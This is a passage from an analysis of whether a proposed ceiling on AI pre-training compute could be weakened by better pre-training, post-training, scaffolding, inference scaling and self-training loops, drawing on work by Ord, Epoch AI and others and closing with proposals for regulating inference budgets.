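### Better pre-training methods

Developers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of pre-training by improving data, model designs and training settings. These gains are separate from post-training and scaffolding because they increase the capability gained from each counted FLOP. Naval designers similarly gave ships more speed or armour within the same 10,000 tons.

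Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, while other estimates are about six and between 16 and 60. The next table applies each figure to the proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The middle column shows how soon a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today could fit under the ceiling.

| Yearly gain | Time until the model fits under the ceiling | Total gain after two years |
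|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 years | 9 times |
| 6 times | About 15 months | 36 times |
| 16 times | About 10 months | 256 times |
| 60 times | About 6 months | 3,600 times |

Yearly revisions to the ceiling would let governments keep up at the low end but would come too late at the high end.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what to include. An estimate that tracks the cheapest model to reach a certain test score also picks up gains from post-training and distillation. The tenfold saving that Epoch AI describes for reasoning models would appear in such an estimate as one or two years of very fast progress, although it could happen only once. Test scores can also exaggerate the gain. Epoch AI notes that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in other work. The higher estimates may therefore be a better measure of how quickly small models catch up on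 tests than of progress in pre-training. Multiplying one of them by a separate gain for post-training could count the same improvement twice.

### How much the gains depend on the base model

If post-training can only bring out abilities that a model already has, a ceiling on pre-training would also limit later gains. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this view of post-training, describing its methods as "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides".

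*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and about 24 percent of its attempts succeeded. In this experiment, reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

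These were easy problems, though. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests why studies of harder or less familiar tasks often reach the opposite conclusion. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning let models solve problems that the original model could not solve in 128 attempts, but only if pre-training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. A base model far too weak for a task fails the second condition.

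The most direct comparison of weaker and stronger models uses chess. Shen and colleagues pre-trained models of different sizes on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models that had seen more games scored higher before reinforcement learning and gained more from each tenfold increase in it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a billion-parameter language model on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. On hard puzzles, the chess models also began choosing correct moves after reinforcement learning that they had almost never chosen before, which is hard to explain as greater reliability alone.

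*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, also found that larger models learned more efficiently, though the advantage shrank among the largest models. With the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because a smaller model completes more training steps.

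The chess results also show why it could matter whether a compute ceiling covers all training or only pre-training. Shen and colleagues looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at large ones. If that holds for much larger models, a low ceiling on total training compute would lead developers to spend most of their compute on pre-training. A ceiling on pre-training alone would leave reinforcement learning as the only way to use more training compute, though it would improve the model less than a stronger base would. But the largest chess pre-training runs used about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 15,000 times less than the proposed ceiling, so applying these results to models near the ceiling is only a guess.

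The gains from scaffolding also depend on the base model. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that many of the methods they studied worked only on large enough models. More recently, OpenAI's context features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3 to 38.3 percent at maximum reasoning, and the stronger Astra's from 62.7 to 98.6 percent. Sol's score nearly tripled, but Astra gained more points and had almost no room left to improve. The difference in points is approximate because the two models played different sets of games. Even with the context features, Sol still scored lower than Astra did without them.

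The proposed pre-training limits would still leave developers with useful models to build on. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, took only about four times as much compute as their limit would allow. Developers could also continue building scaffolding around the larger models that the agreement would let them keep.

Without a ceiling, stronger models often overtake scaffolded systems quickly. Land wrote that soon after he submitted his system, new models had narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost. He expects the gap between such systems and the best model inside them to keep shrinking. Google's co-mathematician set a record of 48 percent on one tier of FrontierMath in May 2026, and in September OpenAI reported 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the same tier. A ceiling would slow the arrival of stronger models, so scaffolding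 would give a longer-lasting lead and developers would have more reason to pay for it.

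## Capability gained through inference compute

Limits on training compute don't cover inference, so a developer could let its model reason for longer, or try each problem many times, without using any of its allowance. How much this would weaken the limits depends on how much training compute a given amount of inference can replace, and on where inference can no longer replace training.

### Ord's argument about training limits

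Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) asks what would happen to AI regulation if companies put most of their additional compute into inference. At the time, staff at leading AI companies were telling reporters that pre-training models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains. OpenAI's o1, meanwhile, did better the longer it reasoned. Ord's answer depends on whether companies use the additional inference to serve customers or to train the next model.

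If they use it to serve customers, a model trained below a legal threshold could perform like one trained above it. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The extra inference is equivalent to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. That is above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although the developer used only a tenth of the training compute that triggers the European threshold.

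If companies instead use inference inside the laboratory, a model can reason at length to produce good examples for training a new model. Ord thinks this might simply relieve a shortage of training data. If a company could repeat the process many times, it might also lead to very fast progress.

Ord later softened his claim about serving customers. In February 2025 he wrote that using more inference compute for this purpose would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". That October, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), in which he wrote only that it would "potentially undermine" such rules. He added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from longer reasoning and will probably remain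 the most capable.

The softer wording fits the evidence better. Ord notes that gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so a 10,000-fold increase is near the limit of what anyone has measured. His evidence for increases that large is that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles. But o3 was also a better model, so the comparison doesn't show that o1-mini could have used the extra compute well.

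Capability that depends on inference is also harder to deploy widely. If each answer takes 100 times more compute, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many copies of the model. That is a serious problem for a company with millions of customers, but not for someone who wants a few answers about, say, a chemical weapon. By Ord's rough figures, a model like GPT-4 is trained on about 10^13 tokens and generates about 1,000 per answer. Its owner could use trillions of tokens on one question before the compute became noticeable next to that used for training.

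### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ord's rule of thumb draws on work from before the first reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, examined five ways to exchange one kind of compute for the other. These included searching through future moves in the board game Hex, and having a model write many programs and keep the best. In general, saving one order of magnitude of training compute cost one to two orders of magnitude more inference. The rate depended on the task:

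| Type of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or skills | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check, such as code and formal proofs | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

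When software can easily check answers and discard the wrong ones, a model needs to succeed only once in a million attempts. Without a reliable check, somebody has to choose which answers to submit, and extra attempts eventually stop helping because they pick wrong ones. When AlphaCode, a programming model, could submit only ten of its programs per problem, compute could be traded between training and inference over a range of about one order of magnitude of training compute and 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute.

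The figures in the last row are the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson got them by extending a formula over twice the range of their data, and on an easier mathematics test the returns to extra attempts fell to zero.

They also drew curves of equal capability, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis. Each curve joins the combinations that give the same score, and it looks roughly like a letter L. The left side is almost vertical because a model with too little training can't reach the score however long it runs. The right side is almost flat because even a very well-trained model needs some inference compute to produce an answer. Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other only around the bend, which Epoch AI says often covers a few orders of magnitude.

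A training ceiling is a vertical line on this chart. Developers can still reach any score whose curve crosses the line, if they pay for the inference required where it crosses, but they can't reach a score whose curve lies entirely to the right of the line.

### Test results from reasoning models

Extra inference compute helped older models less than it helps recent ones. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of recent small models using more inference compute to catch up with larger ones. A Qwen model with four billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting with a new inference method. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These are selected successes, so they show that extra inference compute can make up for a smaller or weaker model, but not how often it does.

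Ruiloba Portilla (2026) studied a broader set of models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, which proposed the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that he was assessing, but the conclusions are his own. He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and matched them to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main comparisons used four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted results into eight bands by number of tokens generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

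Ruiloba Portilla found that scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off, for models released in every half-year he studied. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. He concludes that inference compute makes training-compute thresholds less effective but not useless.

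The levelling-off is weaker evidence than it looks. No score can exceed 100 percent, so any curve has to flatten as models approach the top of a test. Each band also contains different models, so the curve doesn't show how one model's score changes with more tokens. Models with more training compute may also have better data and post-training, which would exaggerate the effect of training compute. The study also leaves out repeated attempts at the same problem, the method with the largest gains in Villalobos and Atkinson's work.

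Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. Training the larger took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about nine times the 5.5 × 10^23 used for the smaller. MIRI's ceiling would allow the smaller model and forbid the larger. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from longer reasoning depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of AI agents, the smaller model gained more. Each of these rates of gain comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

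The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks, but his own results contradict this. If a smaller model gains least from extra tokens on hard tasks, inference is a poor substitute for training on those tasks. A training ceiling should therefore restrict difficult work more than easy work.

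### The GPQA example in tokens and in compute

Ruiloba Portilla takes his exchange rate between training and inference from GPQA Diamond. To score 70 percent, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. He may have mistaken a factor of 14 for 1.4 orders of magnitude. With the correct figure, it takes less extra inference to make up for a given reduction in training than he reports.

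Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a smaller model uses less compute per token. Ord notes in an appendix that developers who want the most from their training compute usually increase parameters and data by the same factor. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then have about a third as many parameters. It would need 14.4 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as much inference compute.

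Real models don't always follow this rule. The two gpt-oss models use 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion parameters for each token, a much smaller difference than their training compute would suggest. With that ratio, the extra tokens would take about ten times as much compute. The table shows how much the result depends on the unit:

| Measure of extra inference for a tenth of the training compute | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
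|---|---|---|
| Tokens, as Ruiloba Portilla states it | 25 | 1.4 |
| Tokens, recalculated from his counts | 14.4 | 1.16 |
| Compute, with parameters and data scaled equally | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| Compute, with the gpt-oss ratio of parameters | 10 | 1.0 |

Ruiloba Portilla considers his figure, which is in tokens, consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders of magnitude in compute. Converted to compute, however, his example falls at or below the bottom of that range.

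The estimate is rough for two other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, compute per token is proportional to model size at short context lengths. A model that reasons at great length uses more compute per token, which would raise the compute figures. The study's training bands are also half an order of magnitude wide, so models in bands nominally ten times apart could differ by about 3 to 30 times.

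The example suggests that a developer held to a tenth of the training compute could sometimes match a larger model by using about five to ten times the running compute. But one score on one test can't establish a general ratio. The smaller models might need far more tokens to reach a higher score, or might never reach it.

### Spending on unsolved mathematics problems

In September 2026 Epoch AI tested five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The test is therefore one of the tasks on which extra inference should help most, although translating a proof into Lean can take more work than finding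 it.

Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, larger budgets and different agent software, and it solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the fixed-budget run.

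| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600. Nearly all the rest of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so repeated attempts added no new solutions. Extra attempts helped on only three problems, which Astra could solve but not reliably.

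A pricing mistake gave Astra a larger budget than Epoch AI intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the run at those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. The extra money also let Astra solve problem 1, for $405, but Epoch AI left this out of the official score because it exceeded $300. At Astra's actual prices, the whole run must have cost about $37,000. Astra solved two problems within the intended $20,000, three for about $37,000 and five for over $220,000. The later attempts were unsystematic, so these figures do not properly measure the returns to inference, but the cost of each additional solution clearly rose steeply.

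By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). In September, Epoch AI had noted that AI companies disclose little about how they get such results. Outsiders don't know how many attempts OpenAI made or what they cost, so they can't tell how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from more inference.

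### Falling prices and the cost of each task

Inference that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses price data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI to estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI earlier found that prices fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, including 40 times a year for matching GPT-4's score on a set of science questions. Those figures use the price per token, so they don't account for models that need more tokens to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla measured the cost of running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests and found a median fall of 73 times a year. His weighted average is 32,000 times a year, mostly because o1 was so expensive, and it drops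 to 27 when he leaves out the score level that o1 affects.

The lower estimates seem safer. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27 percent of FrontierMath's problems. That December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell less than the token count did, to about a third in eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year.

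Ord expects the cost of long reasoning to remain a burden, but Epoch AI disagrees. Ord looked at what it costs to run leading models on tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI objects that he included only models that were state of the art when they were released, and so missed how cheaply later models do the same work. At the fastest rate of cost decline Epoch AI considers, a task that initially costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

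They mostly measure different things. The cost of the best available result can rise while the cost of any fixed result falls, and *The Price of Progress* describes both trends. The cost of a fixed result matters more for a training limit. If a developer pays five to ten times more per answer to match a larger model, and prices fall by five to ten times a year, the developer would reach the larger model's original cost per answer in about a year.

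But a ceiling would probably slow the fall in prices, because part of that fall comes from distilling larger models into smaller ones, and a ceiling would limit how strong the larger models could become. Better chips and software for running models would still lower costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A regulator who counted only operations would miss much of that growth.

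### Training models on their own reasoning

Ord's argument about inference inside the laboratory has a precedent in AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying human games. It improved by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network, random at first, estimated which moves were promising and who was winning.
2. The program played 25,000 games against itself. It called the network thousands of times to search through possible continuations, which made it a stronger player than the network alone.
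3. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games.
4. The program started again with the improved network.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Its rating was then 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and just over 3,000 for the best human players. Training alone had made the network about as strong as a professional, but the program still needed a lot of inference compute to play far beyond human level.

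Ord suggests that a company could do the same with a language model, by training it to give the answers it now reaches through long reasoning and then letting the improved model reason at length in turn. He isn't confident that this would work, because the gains might level off quickly, or each round might need a larger model or take too long. In the October version he added that nobody had yet seen a company make this work with language models, which "should give pause".

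This method suits Go unusually well because the rules determine who has won. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming is already a simple version of the method. It is unclear whether many rounds would keep producing better models, especially in subjects without reliable checks.

There is little public evidence that a model can train a successor better than itself. Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, but OpenAI has not published enough to show how much this helped. Distillation reduces the compute needed to use existing abilities, but it isn't evidence that a successor can surpass the model that trained it.

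Ruiloba Portilla looks for signs that companies are preparing for such a loop. Developers are training smaller models on more data than a standard formula for dividing training compute between parameters and data recommends, and model size relative to that formula is halving about every 15 months. Smaller models need less compute to generate reasoning, which would help a company produce training data in bulk, but would also help one that only wanted to serve customers cheaply. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to cut inference costs for the second reason. The trend is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop exists, and Ruiloba Portilla accepts that his data can't settle the question.

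Someone outside the company would need to know how much of the training data came from earlier models, how many attempts the company discarded, and whether the new model beats one that used the same compute for ordinary training. Companies rarely publish any of this. Ord also points out that the European duties apply when a company places a model on the EU market, so a company could keep improving an internal model without outsiders knowing.

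Discarded attempts could use a great deal of compute. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. If a company generates 100 answers for each one it keeps, then trains a model of the same size once on the kept answers, generation takes about 33 times as much compute as training. MIRI's proposed agreement, unlike the European guidelines, never counts that compute as training. A post-training run at its limit of 10^23 FLOP could therefore use data that took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate, more than three times the main ceiling. The numerical limit would allow such a run, though inspectors could refuse it.

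### Rules for inference budgets

Some researchers want to regulate how much inference a model can use as well as how it was trained. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes three additions to the European code of practice for AI developers:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget available for a single call to the model, and support the figure with logs that auditors could check.
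- They would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum budget.
- For high-risk uses, they would record the model's full reasoning and let auditors read it on request.

The poster's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 even though its training compute was well below the European threshold. This is good evidence that the threshold can miss a strong model. It is weaker evidence about inference. Since o1 also reasons at length, the comparison doesn't show that R1 made up for less training by reasoning longer.

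Testing at the maximum budget is the most useful of the three changes, and Europe has partly adopted it, since the code of practice, as Ord notes, already requires developers to account for inference compute. Declaring a budget for each call would achieve less, because an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that the combined compute of those calls can far exceed the compute used to train the model. A limit on each task would be closer to what matters, though a user could still start the same task many times, as Epoch AI did with the Erdős problems.

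Goemans and colleagues suggest a more practical standard for tests. Developers would ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. A company could test separately for a hobbyist with $300 and a well-funded group with $220,000, but it would still have to guess which methods those people would use.

Ord considers changing the threshold so that a law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above 10^24 FLOP with post-training that prepares it for long reasoning. This would cover models like DeepSeek-R1, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training count, and the rule would lose much of the simplicity that makes compute attractive as a measure.

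These rules are hardest to apply to models with public weights. Caparelli Piochi would require developers of such models only to state an inference budget in the documentation, because they don't control the computers that run the models. Anyone who downloads the weights can exceed that budget by renting more chips.
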